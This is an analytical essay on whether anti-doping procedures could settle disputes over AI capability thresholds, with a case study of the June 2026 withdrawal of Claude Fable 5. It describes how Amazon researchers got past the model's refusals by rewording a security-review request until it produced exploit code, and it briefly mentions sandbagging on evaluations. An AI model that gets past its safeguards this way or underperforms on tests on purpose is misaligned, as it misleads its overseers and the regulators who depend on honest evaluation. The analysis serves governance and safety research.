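# Where the anti-doping analogy fails for disputes over AI capability

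## How anti-doping settles a disputed finding, and how disputes over AI capability arise

Anti-doping is the system of rules, tests and hearings that organised sport uses to enforce its bans on performance-enhancing drugs and methods. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), founded in 1999, maintains the common rules, the World Anti-Doping Code. Walsh, McDermott and Bloodworth (2026) describe WADA as a public-private hybrid. Governments supply half its budget and the International Olympic Committee supplies the other half. Sports bodies sign the Code directly, while 191 states have ratified a UNESCO convention that commits them to it. When a laboratory finds a banned substance in an athlete's urine and the athlete disputes the result, everyone involved knows beforehand who will examine the sample, what counts as proof and who makes the final decision.

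Artificial intelligence has no such system. Companies and legislators have begun to attach duties to what an AI model can do. For example, a developer may have to guard a model more closely, or hold back its release, once the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Whether a model has reached that point is a question of fact, and people with a stake in the answer can disagree about it. Anti-doping is an obvious place to look for a way to settle these disagreements, particularly between states, because it already produces scientific findings that bind athletes from rival countries.

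### The sample and the laboratory

The process starts with the Prohibited List, WADA's catalogue of banned substances and methods. The *World Anti-Doping Code 2021* (2021), in force until 31 December 2026, requires WADA to publish a new List at least once a year. WADA may add a substance that meets two of three criteria: it can enhance performance, it can harm the athlete's health, or its use violates what WADA calls the spirit of sport. WADA also lists substances that can hide the use of others. An athlete cannot challenge these decisions at a hearing, even with good evidence that the drug does not improve performance.

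Suppose a national anti-doping agency picks a runner for a urine test. A doping control officer notifies the runner and watches them provide the urine. The runner divides it between two bottles, A and B, and seals both. The officer records the bottles' code number on a form, and the laboratory receives the code without the runner's name. WADA governs this stage through a separate testing standard, which covers everything from planning tests to transporting samples, according to WADA's *Summary of Major Changes from the 2023 ISTI to the 2026 ISTI*. Refusing or evading a test is itself a violation, as is tampering with a sample. An athlete who must report their whereabouts also commits a violation by accumulating three missed tests or reporting failures within twelve months.

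Only a laboratory that WADA has accredited or otherwise approved can produce the finding behind a case of this kind. Its analysts follow WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2021). They screen a small portion of urine from the A bottle. If the result is suspicious, they run a confirmation procedure, at least as selective as the screening, on a fresh portion from the same bottle. For most substances this combines chromatography, which separates the compounds in the urine, with mass spectrometry, which identifies them. Each batch includes control samples with and without the substance so that the analysts can spot a faulty run. For most banned substances any confirmed amount is enough, but for some the measured value must exceed a decision limit, which is a legal threshold plus an allowance for measurement error. At least two certifying scientists independently review the data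 before the laboratory reports an adverse analytical finding, normally within twenty days of receiving the sample.

This report carries great weight because of strict liability, the principle that the presence of a banned substance in the sample is itself the violation, whether or not the athlete took it knowingly or carelessly. A panel considers fault afterwards, when it sets the penalty. *The Anti-Doping Dilemma* (Patel, Haberlin-Chambers and Brecker, 2026) describes a professional boxer who received a four-year ban despite arguing that the ingestion was unintentional, and reports calls to match sanctions more closely to blame. For settling disputes, though, strict liability has a large practical advantage, because a chemist can determine whether a violation occurred.

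### The athlete's challenge

The anti-doping organisation in charge of the case reviews the finding before it accuses anyone. It checks whether the athlete has a medical exemption, whether a permitted route of administration explains the result, and whether the testing or laboratory work appears to have departed from the required standards. If the finding stands, the organisation notifies the athlete. For the substances that WADA treats most severely, it must also provisionally suspend the athlete before any hearing on the merits.

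The athlete can now request analysis of the B sample, and the organisation can order it too. The same laboratory does the work unless WADA approves another in exceptional circumstances. Under the laboratory standard, the athlete and up to two representatives may watch the staff open the bottle, take portions from it and reseal it. Before the staff open it, they check that the seal is intact and that the code matches the paperwork. If the athlete or representatives refuse to sign because the bottle appears to have been tampered with or the numbers differ, the laboratory must stop and ask for instructions. If the athlete stays away, an independent witness makes the same checks.

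If the B analysis is negative, the whole test counts as negative. The laboratory must tell the organisation and WADA immediately and investigate why its two results differ. If the athlete waives the B analysis, the A result alone is sufficient proof. Because the same laboratory normally handles both bottles, the second analysis protects the athlete mainly against a mislabelled, contaminated or mishandled A sample. It protects much less against a flaw in the method, which the laboratory would probably repeat.

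The athlete can also ask to see the records that support the laboratory's finding, which the laboratory compiles into a documentation package. The laboratory sends this package on request to the organisation or to WADA, and the athlete gets a copy from that body. If the laboratory's accreditation covers the method, WADA does not require the laboratory to hand over the studies that validated the method or its own scores in proficiency tests, in which a laboratory analyses material whose true content the examiner knows.

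Those limits fit with the presumption in the laboratory's favour. A hearing panel assumes that an accredited laboratory followed the standard until the athlete shows that the laboratory more likely than not departed from it in a way that could reasonably have caused the finding. The anti-doping organisation must then prove that the departure did not cause the finding.

Panels presume that the analytical methods and decision limits WADA has approved are scientifically valid. An athlete who wants to dispute a method or limit must first notify WADA, which may then join the case and defend it. In cases before the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which hears final appeals in international doping cases, the arbitrators must appoint a scientific expert to assist them if WADA asks for one.

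At the hearing, the anti-doping organisation must prove the violation to the "comfortable satisfaction" of an impartial panel, the Code's term for a standard above the balance of probability and below proof beyond reasonable doubt. If an athlete refuses to appear and answer questions, the panel may draw an adverse inference. Both the losing side and WADA may appeal. In international cases the appeal goes to CAS, whose arbitrators hear the evidence afresh instead of only looking for errors in the first decision. If the athlete, the organisation and WADA all agree, they can skip the first hearing and go straight to CAS. A final ban applies in every sport and country the Code covers.

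### What changes on 1 January 2027

According to WAKO Asia's *WADA Approved 2027 Code and International Standards* (2026), WADA's governing bodies approved new editions of the Code and its standards in Busan, South Korea, on 5 December 2025. The new editions take effect on 1 January 2027. *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, calls the revision "an evolution rather than a revolution", and that description fits the steps above. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* keeps strict liability, the roles of the A and B samples, the standard of proof and the presumption in the laboratory's favour.

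Several steps will change. WADA will have to consult an expert advisory group before it decides that a substance enhances performance or endangers health. The testing standard will split into one standard for testing and another for intelligence and investigations, according to *Changes to blood sample collection waiting times from 1 April 2026* (2026), a notice from UKAD, the British anti-doping agency. A new comment in the Code rules out the argument that a breach of the rules was so "fundamental" that the finding must be set aside. The athlete will still have to show that the breach could reasonably have caused the finding. An athlete under provisional suspension will have to apply at a lower level to have the suspension lifted before going to CAS, where a single arbitrator will decide.

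The largest addition concerns cases that never reach a hearing. If an anti-doping organisation wants to drop a case after an adverse analytical finding has passed its initial review, it will have to seek an opinion from an Independent Review Expert. WADA reserves this for rare situations and gives the example of several athletes whose findings probably came from one contaminated source. Patel and colleagues describe a similar controversy, in which 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for the same drug in 2021 and escaped sanction after officials accepted a contamination explanation without independent verification. The anti-doping organisation still makes the final decision, which can be appealed. If it ignores the expert's advice to proceed and an appeal later establishes a violation, it must pay the appealing parties' costs and may face compliance proceedings.

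### How disputes over AI capability arise

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model that triggers a duty, a limit or a ban. Rule-makers are mostly concerned with dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological or chemical weapons, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or doing AI research well enough to speed up the creation of stronger models. Depending on the rule, a developer whose model crosses a threshold may have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone with a copy to run it. It may also have to add safeguards, meaning training, filters and monitoring that stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities. Under a strict treaty, it might have to stop training altogether.

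Developers set many of the current thresholds themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists the abilities the company watches for and the precautions it intends to take when a model acquires them. The company usually runs or commissions the tests, interprets the results and decides what its framework requires, which is like an athlete choosing the laboratory and writing the List.

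Legislators have tended to prefer quantities that an official can check more easily. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and it presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding that threshold, and the European Commission can accept or reject the argument, so European law already provides for one form of capability dispute. California's 2025 law on frontier AI lets large developers set their own thresholds but requires them to publish how they define and assess those thresholds. Some proposed international agreements go further. States would forbid models above an agreed level and check one another's compliance, which would make governments the parties to a dispute.

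To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, testers carry out a capability evaluation. They choose tasks to stand in for the ability, since they cannot let a model attack a real power grid. For hacking, they might build a simulated company network, give the model a command line and instruct it to reach a protected file. They count how often it succeeds and compare the rate with a score fixed beforehand, or with the performance of human specialists. For weapons, they may instead measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. They estimate uplift as the difference in results between a group that works with the model and a comparable group that works without it. The testers must then judge whether success on the stand-in tasks means that the model has the ability the rule describes.

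A model seldom shows everything it can do in response to a first request, so testers try to bring out its full ability, a process called elicitation. They rewrite the instructions, supply tools such as a web browser or a program for running code, allow repeated attempts, or train the model further on similar tasks. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on any one attempt will usually fail a single-attempt test, but it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty independent attempts. Testers may also need a version of the model without its safeguards, because a refusal does not show that the model lacks the ability. Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, can also hide a model's ability, whether the model does this itself or its developer arranges it.

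A capability dispute is a disagreement between a developer or state and another party over whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Either conclusion can be disputed. If a regulator concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, the developer may answer that the tasks were artificial, or that the testers gave the model help no real user would have. If the developer reports that its model remains below the threshold, an outside tester, a regulator or one of the company's own employees may object that the developer did too little to elicit the model's capabilities. In a dispute between states, each government would have reason to distrust tests the other had run on models from its own companies. Doping hearings, by contrast, are almost always about positive results. An athlete has no motive to contest a negative one, although WADA or the organisation that collected the sample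 can have it reanalysed years later.

Disputes over AI capability differ from doping disputes in four ways that affect how much AI governance can borrow from anti-doping. First, a model's measured ability depends on how much effort the testers put into elicitation, whereas the contents of a urine sample are fixed once the athlete has sealed the bottles. Second, developers keep the model and most of the records about it instead of handing them over as athletes do with a sample. Third, a chemist can identify a banned substance by its structure, but rule-makers have to define a capability before anyone can test for it. Fourth, sports bodies can require athletes to accept their tribunals in order to compete, but a state must agree to be judged.

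## Three views on borrowing anti-doping procedure

Someone who accepts all four differences could still hold any of three views. The full-transfer view is that an agreement on AI should copy the whole anti-doping system, including common rules, accredited laboratories and a standing tribunal. The arms-control view is that an agreement should ignore anti-doping, because a dispute between states over AI resembles a dispute over weapons, in which inspectors report and governments decide. The selective view is that an agreement should adopt only a few anti-doping procedures, such as the sealed second sample.

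No one appears to have proposed anti-doping as a model for governing AI. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), writers on international AI governance most often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Casini (2009), in *Global Hybrid Public-Private Bodies*, asked whether WADA could be a model for global administration, but in general terms and long before the current debate about AI. In practice, the two fields meet when AI is used to catch dopers, as at the November 2025 workshop described in UKAD's *14 Anti-Doping Organisations gather in Lausanne to discuss data analytics and AI*. The full analogy is therefore a construction, though real people support parts of it, usually without thinking of sport.

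### Copying the whole system

The best argument for full transfer is that anti-doping also started with scattered rules and disputed science. Pavot (2025) recounts in *The International Legal Framework for Fighting Doping in Sport* that the International Olympic Committee began testing in 1967, while each sports federation kept its own rules and some states ran doping programmes. A scandal at the 1998 Tour de France led governments and sports bodies to found WADA together the following year. Nearly all elite athletes now come under one Code, one network of about 30 accredited laboratories and one final court of appeal. Under a Council of Europe protocol, a test in one member state is valid in the others.

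Sports bodies and governments built all this without settling the science or even the purpose of the rules. WADA has revised the Code three times, and legal scholars still criticise the criteria for banning a substance. Supporters of full transfer can argue that AI regulators must also act on incomplete evidence, and that a common procedure would at least make their decisions consistent.

Testing of AI models today looks much like doping control before WADA. Evaluators depend on companies that volunteer access, so they have to "stay on their good side", an interviewee says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The major developers have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, but a writer for Lawfare points out that it lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The Cato Institute (2026) complains that nobody outside the process knows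 why the US government considered certain models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. Cato opposes government vetting altogether, so it agrees only with the diagnosis. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* concludes that when the government and a developer disagree about a model's danger, there is "no neutral way to settle it", which suits the case for full transfer.

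### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came closest to proposing such a system. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, he called for an American standards body to examine the most capable models. His template was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates stockbrokers under federal supervision.

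The body would choose a set of benchmarks, which are standard collections of test tasks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". The developer would share the model for review up to 30 days before release. Examiners would test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. They would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually add some that developers had never seen, so nobody could tune a model to pass them. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the procedure had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass it before deployment in the United States.

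Parts of this plan have close counterparts in sport. The benchmarks would serve some of the same functions as the Prohibited List but would be revised more often. The rules could cover frontier models from any country, and Hassabis hopes they will become a starting point for shared international standards. However, the plan includes no hearing, second examination or appeal for a developer that disputes whether its model reached the benchmark thresholds or failed the review.

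Hassabis wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Other AI company leaders disagree about who should make the final decision. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers a federal agency that could block releases from the day the agency starts work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

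### Licensed verifiers and who pays them

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would rely on several private examiners instead of one central body. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, a centre within the Department of Commerce would license independent verification organisations, and every large frontier developer would have to retain one. The verifier would check whether the developer's own safety framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. The centre could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or used obsolete methods.

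The successor bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps licensed verifiers but requires only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain one. The House referred it to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

One clause of the bill resembles B-sample testing, because it lets the government order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding. The same verifier may do both assessments, just as the same laboratory normally tests both of an athlete's samples. But a verifier's task is much less like a laboratory's. WADA's laboratories follow one standard and answer a narrow question about a substance. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough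 for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it, so two licensed verifiers could disagree about the same model without either breaking a rule.

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier with a reputation for strictness could lose clients to a milder competitor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers, so a verifier that offended one could lose a fifth of its market. The Institute suggests that with so few developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudged the risk would lose its own money.

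Supporters of licensed verifiers rely on government supervision to keep the verifiers honest. Fathom, a non-profit that has drafted model legislation for the idea, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter would be three separate entities. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN concedes that people will always suspect bias in a "pay-for-play business", and proposes having accreditors oversee the testers. Fathom also stresses the government's power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work proves unsound.

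The bill partly supports this reply. A verifier would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry before receiving a licence. It would lose the licence if models it had verified proved to have inadequate protections, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to act. The Comptroller General would report on the verifiers' independence every year. The bill also forbids making payment for a separate compliance audit depend on the result.

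These rules would probably catch a corrupt or incompetent verifier. They would be less effective against a lenient one, because the developer would still choose from the licensed list and catastrophes are too rare to expose leniency quickly. The bill also protects verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which removes one deterrent to leniency.

Anti-doping keeps the athlete further from the examiner. The anti-doping organisation responsible for the case, not the athlete, chooses a WADA-approved laboratory to analyse the A sample. Anti-doping organisations also pay for the testing they order.

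The organisations that order tests can have conflicts of interest too. A federation may not want a scandal involving its stars, and Pavot explains that the International Testing Agency, created in 2018, tests on behalf of federations to avoid such conflicts. National agencies face a similar conflict when their country hosts a championship. WADA's president said in June 2026 that visiting athletes had not always received the same treatment as the host country's athletes, according to Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026). A month later, WADA proposed that the host's agency should not plan the tests or select the athletes, and that any of its staff who collected samples should not collect them from their own country's athletes, as Xinhua's *WADA proposes anti-doping rule changes for host nations at major events* (2026) reports.

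The comparison suggests that who chooses the examiner matters more than who pays. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund and let a public body assign the examiners. According to Fathom, Anthropic has proposed pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. Hassabis's plan would also prevent such shopping, since every developer would face the same body, but the industry might still influence the standards.

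In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare that risk to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their securities. They propose funding the standards entirely from outside the industry, letting companies pay for shared testing tools, and giving the evaluations to institutions with a record of serving the public. They also expect allied governments to hesitate before accepting an American, industry-funded body as an international arbiter. A rival government would have even more reason to refuse, since an American body would be testing American companies' models, much like a host nation's agency testing the home team.

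### Treating the dispute as arms control

The best argument for the arms-control view is that anti-doping has a poor record with states. Pavot notes that when a government organises doping, there is no clear way to bring it before an international court. CAS can uphold bans on athletes and federations, but the UNESCO convention contains no binding procedure for disputes between its members. Governments would be the main parties to an AI treaty. If they have not accepted a court's judgment over sport, they are unlikely to accept one over a technology they consider vital to their security.

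The evidence would also be more sensitive. Nguyen and colleagues observe that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, while tests of frontier models inevitably will. A full account of how a model broke into a simulated network could help an attacker break into a real one. Governments would be reluctant to let foreign arbitrators see that evidence, let alone publish a reasoned decision based on it.

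Arms control leaves the final decision with governments from the start. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties to inspect each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47% of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate. They say this is because mutual inspection among many states is hard to organise, and because governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. On this record, the United States and China would probably inspect each other under a bilateral agreement, with no equivalent of an accredited laboratory.

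Arms-control methods would also be hard to apply to AI. Inspectors have traditionally looked for a banned object or substance, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect that AI inspectors will have to decide whether a capability is dangerous. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that an inspector can count missiles without knowing how to build one, but that checking a capability requires an inspector as capable as the inspected party.

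One response is to monitor computing hardware instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to chemical weapons inspection, which controls the ingredients as well as the weapons. This may be easier to enforce, but counting chips cannot settle a dispute about what a particular model can do.

Leaving decisions to governments also means that some accusations will never be made. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states do not request special inspections of a suspected violator that has a powerful patron. They therefore propose that unusual patterns of computing activity trigger an inspection automatically.

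### Borrowing single procedures

The selective view allows AI disputes to borrow from both sports tribunals and arms treaties. Its supporters can cite similar selective borrowing from other fields. According to Fathom, the institutions of auditing and product safety, including standards bodies, accreditation and independence rules, transfer well to AI, but the technical methods mostly do not. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want a hybrid for AI, combining an organisation like the one that inspects chemical weapons with a monitoring network like the one that detects nuclear tests. Neither source considers sport, but the same reasoning applies to it.

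Under this approach, a treaty could require a developer to deposit a sealed copy of its model before testing, fix the passing score in advance, and let experts from both sides watch a repeat test. Governments could adopt these procedures without accepting a tribunal, and would still decide what to do about the result. Negotiators could drop a procedure that failed and keep the others.

Borrowing only some anti-doping procedures is difficult because they depend on one another. The presumption in a laboratory's favour is reasonable only because WADA has checked the laboratory and approved the method, and the B sample is useful only because the bottles stay sealed. A treaty that adopted the presumption without the checks would give examiners authority they had not earned. Supporters of selective borrowing therefore have to justify each procedure separately and show what would support it in AI.

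### Where the views disagree

The table lists what each view predicts. The predictions follow from the logic of each view, and no single author has made all of them.

| Point of disagreement | Full transfer | Arms control | Selective borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing effort | A standard protocol will fix the tools, time and number of attempts, and competent laboratories will get matching results. | Each side will say that more or less effort would have changed the result, and governments will weigh rival reports. | A protocol will settle some disputes, mainly those in which a model clearly succeeds. |
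| Control of evidence | Developers will hand over their models as a condition of selling them. | States will refuse to release model weights, and inspectors will rely on hardware records and limited visits. | Developers will accept tests on a sealed copy under joint supervision. |
| Definition of a capability | Experts will publish common thresholds and revise them regularly, and panels will not reopen them. | States will limit things they can count, such as chips, and negotiate over the rest. | Fixed scores will work for narrow, well-defined tasks, and expert judgement will remain necessary elsewhere. |
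| States as parties | States will accept binding rulings in return for access to markets and technology. | States will accept inspectors' reports but keep the decision for themselves. | States will accept binding answers to narrow technical questions but decide the consequences themselves. |

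## The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

No dispute under an AI treaty has yet tested these predictions. The nearest case is a domestic one from June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models after researchers reported a way past the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic agreed that the technique worked but denied that it made the model dangerous.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The company gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against the most dangerous of those abilities. Both sides accepted that the underlying model had these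 abilities, but they disagreed about how much of them the public could reach through Fable 5.

### Release, report and withdrawal

Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before release with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the US government had approved the release. But on release day, the British institute's head of adversarial testing announced "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A universal jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and opens up a wide range of forbidden abilities.

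Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a narrower jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. But *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a source who says Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Amazon's spokesperson has not confirmed either account, saying only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

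A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". The two sides disagree about what happened next. One official said the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and would not describe the threat. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Dario Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak. A source close to Anthropic denied any refusal, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

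The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details. Bloomberg later published the letter, so this complaint can be checked against the text. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable. Anthropic's further claim that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak rests on the company's account.

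The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the decision. A source told Albergotti that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this in the talks about the jailbreak and the export controls. If the suspicion did influence the decision, Anthropic was responding to only part of the case against it.

### An outside reading of the report

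Anthropic privately gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave several Anthropic models code containing security flaws, some already public and others planted by the researchers. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but did related work when the researchers reworded the request. They then needed several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

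Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work and thought no safeguard could block it without making the model worse at repairing software. She told a journalist that Anthropic was not paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026). Still, Anthropic had picked her, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat". She gave the most detailed public account of the report by anyone outside the two companies and the government, but the government had no part in choosing her and did not trust her.

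Anthropic's description also became less reassuring. On 12 June it said that the demonstration it had reviewed uncovered a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Repair is hard to separate from attack here, because attackers can sometimes build an exploit by studying a security patch, as Anthropic acknowledges in its description of the safeguards.

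On 14 June Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and dozens of other specialists asked the government to lift the controls. Their open letter argued that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. Moussouris also signed, but she says her colleagues had not read the Amazon report, so the letter shows how security professionals regard this type of work but cannot confirm what Amazon found.

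### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models.

By then Anthropic had run its own tests. It reports that many less capable models could find the flaws that Fable 5 had found. All eight other models it tried on the exploit could produce the same demonstration. These included an older, smaller Anthropic model, two OpenAI models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

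The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches a conversation and blocks harmful requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Moussouris's prediction was therefore half right, since Anthropic could block the technique but inconvenienced ordinary users by doing so.

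The government has confirmed that a review took place but has said little about it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Anthropic says that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Read literally, that assessment includes the safeguards in place when the government ordered the withdrawal, which would make the order hard to justify. But CAISI's reported assessment, the 99% figure and the comparison with other models all come from Anthropic.

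Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, gave the fullest official explanation when he testified to Congress in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. In his reported answers, he did not describe the evaluation's method or result.

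### The case beside a doping case

An accused athlete can see the records behind the finding, but Anthropic had to infer the accusation from a report that it "believe[d]" to be the basis of the directive. The speed of the order was less unusual. Athletes also face provisional suspension, though only after an approved laboratory's finding, and a hearing follows.

Anthropic had no right to a second analysis under agreed conditions, and no independent panel heard the dispute. The Commerce Department issued the order, negotiated over it and decided when to lift it. Kessler told Congress that this type of letter did not require the review by other departments that a licence application normally receives.

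Lawmakers from both parties asked about the missing steps. On 18 June four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), including Jay Obernolte, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem. On 3 August five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked what procedure an affected company could use to submit technical evidence and seek reconsideration or appeal, and how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk.

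The letter that ended the controls resolved none of this. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the letter recorded three promises by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, but it set no criteria for doing so and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal.

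Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company and Fable 5 customer, sued the government on 23 June. Its complaint argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Export law has traditionally covered the transfer of technology, and a person who sends a prompt to a remote model never receives the model itself. A judge could decide whether the department had exceeded its powers without deciding whether Fable 5 was dangerous, whereas CAS can hear the scientific evidence afresh.

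The dispute ended in a bargain, without a ruling on the finding. When a journalist asked Lutnick in September whether he trusted Amodei, he replied that the government trusted Anthropic because "they've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Another developer still could not tell from the public record how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts.

Even this bargain depended on the developer being American. The Commerce Department could threaten the company with criminal penalties, and the company could send its engineers to Washington within two days. A government worried about a foreign developer's model could not make the same threat, and the developer probably would not send its engineers.

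### A dispute over what the finding meant

The equivalent of a B sample would not have helped settle the dispute, because Anthropic did not claim that Amazon's researchers had mishandled their tests. Repeating their prompts would probably have produced similar outputs.

The parties were applying different tests. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. By that reasoning, a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards is alarming because of the capabilities they restrict. Anthropic examined the outputs obtained through the flaw and found nothing that weaker models could not produce. Both observations can be true. Anti-doping rules settle such questions beforehand, but no public rule specified which of these two tests applied to Fable 5.

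Anthropic's retest suited its side of that argument. It gave the same tasks to other models, so it was a comparison rather than a repeat analysis. Under strict liability, an athlete could not escape a ban by proving that several rivals would also test positive. The comparison is more reasonable for AI because, if the aim is to keep attackers from gaining an ability, withdrawing one model achieves little while others offer the same help.

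The comparison also covers only the outputs that Amazon's researchers obtained, so it does not rule out that a more persistent attacker would have got further. According to CyberScoop, the Amazon report had convinced officials that more serious jailbreaks were coming soon. The British institute's early progress gave them some reason to think so, although Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

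Anthropic, the accused company, ran the retest itself, chose the models for comparison and published the outcome. It had a strong reason to want a favourable result, since Herrera and Nolan describe the controls as an existential threat to a company that had just filed to sell shares to the public. The result is still plausible, because the specialists who signed the open letter had named several of the same models as capable of similar work. But few anti-doping panels would accept an athlete's test of his own urine, even if he had done the chemistry correctly. The government was hardly neutral either, given its earlier fight with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models.

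### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic responded to the dispute by proposing a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
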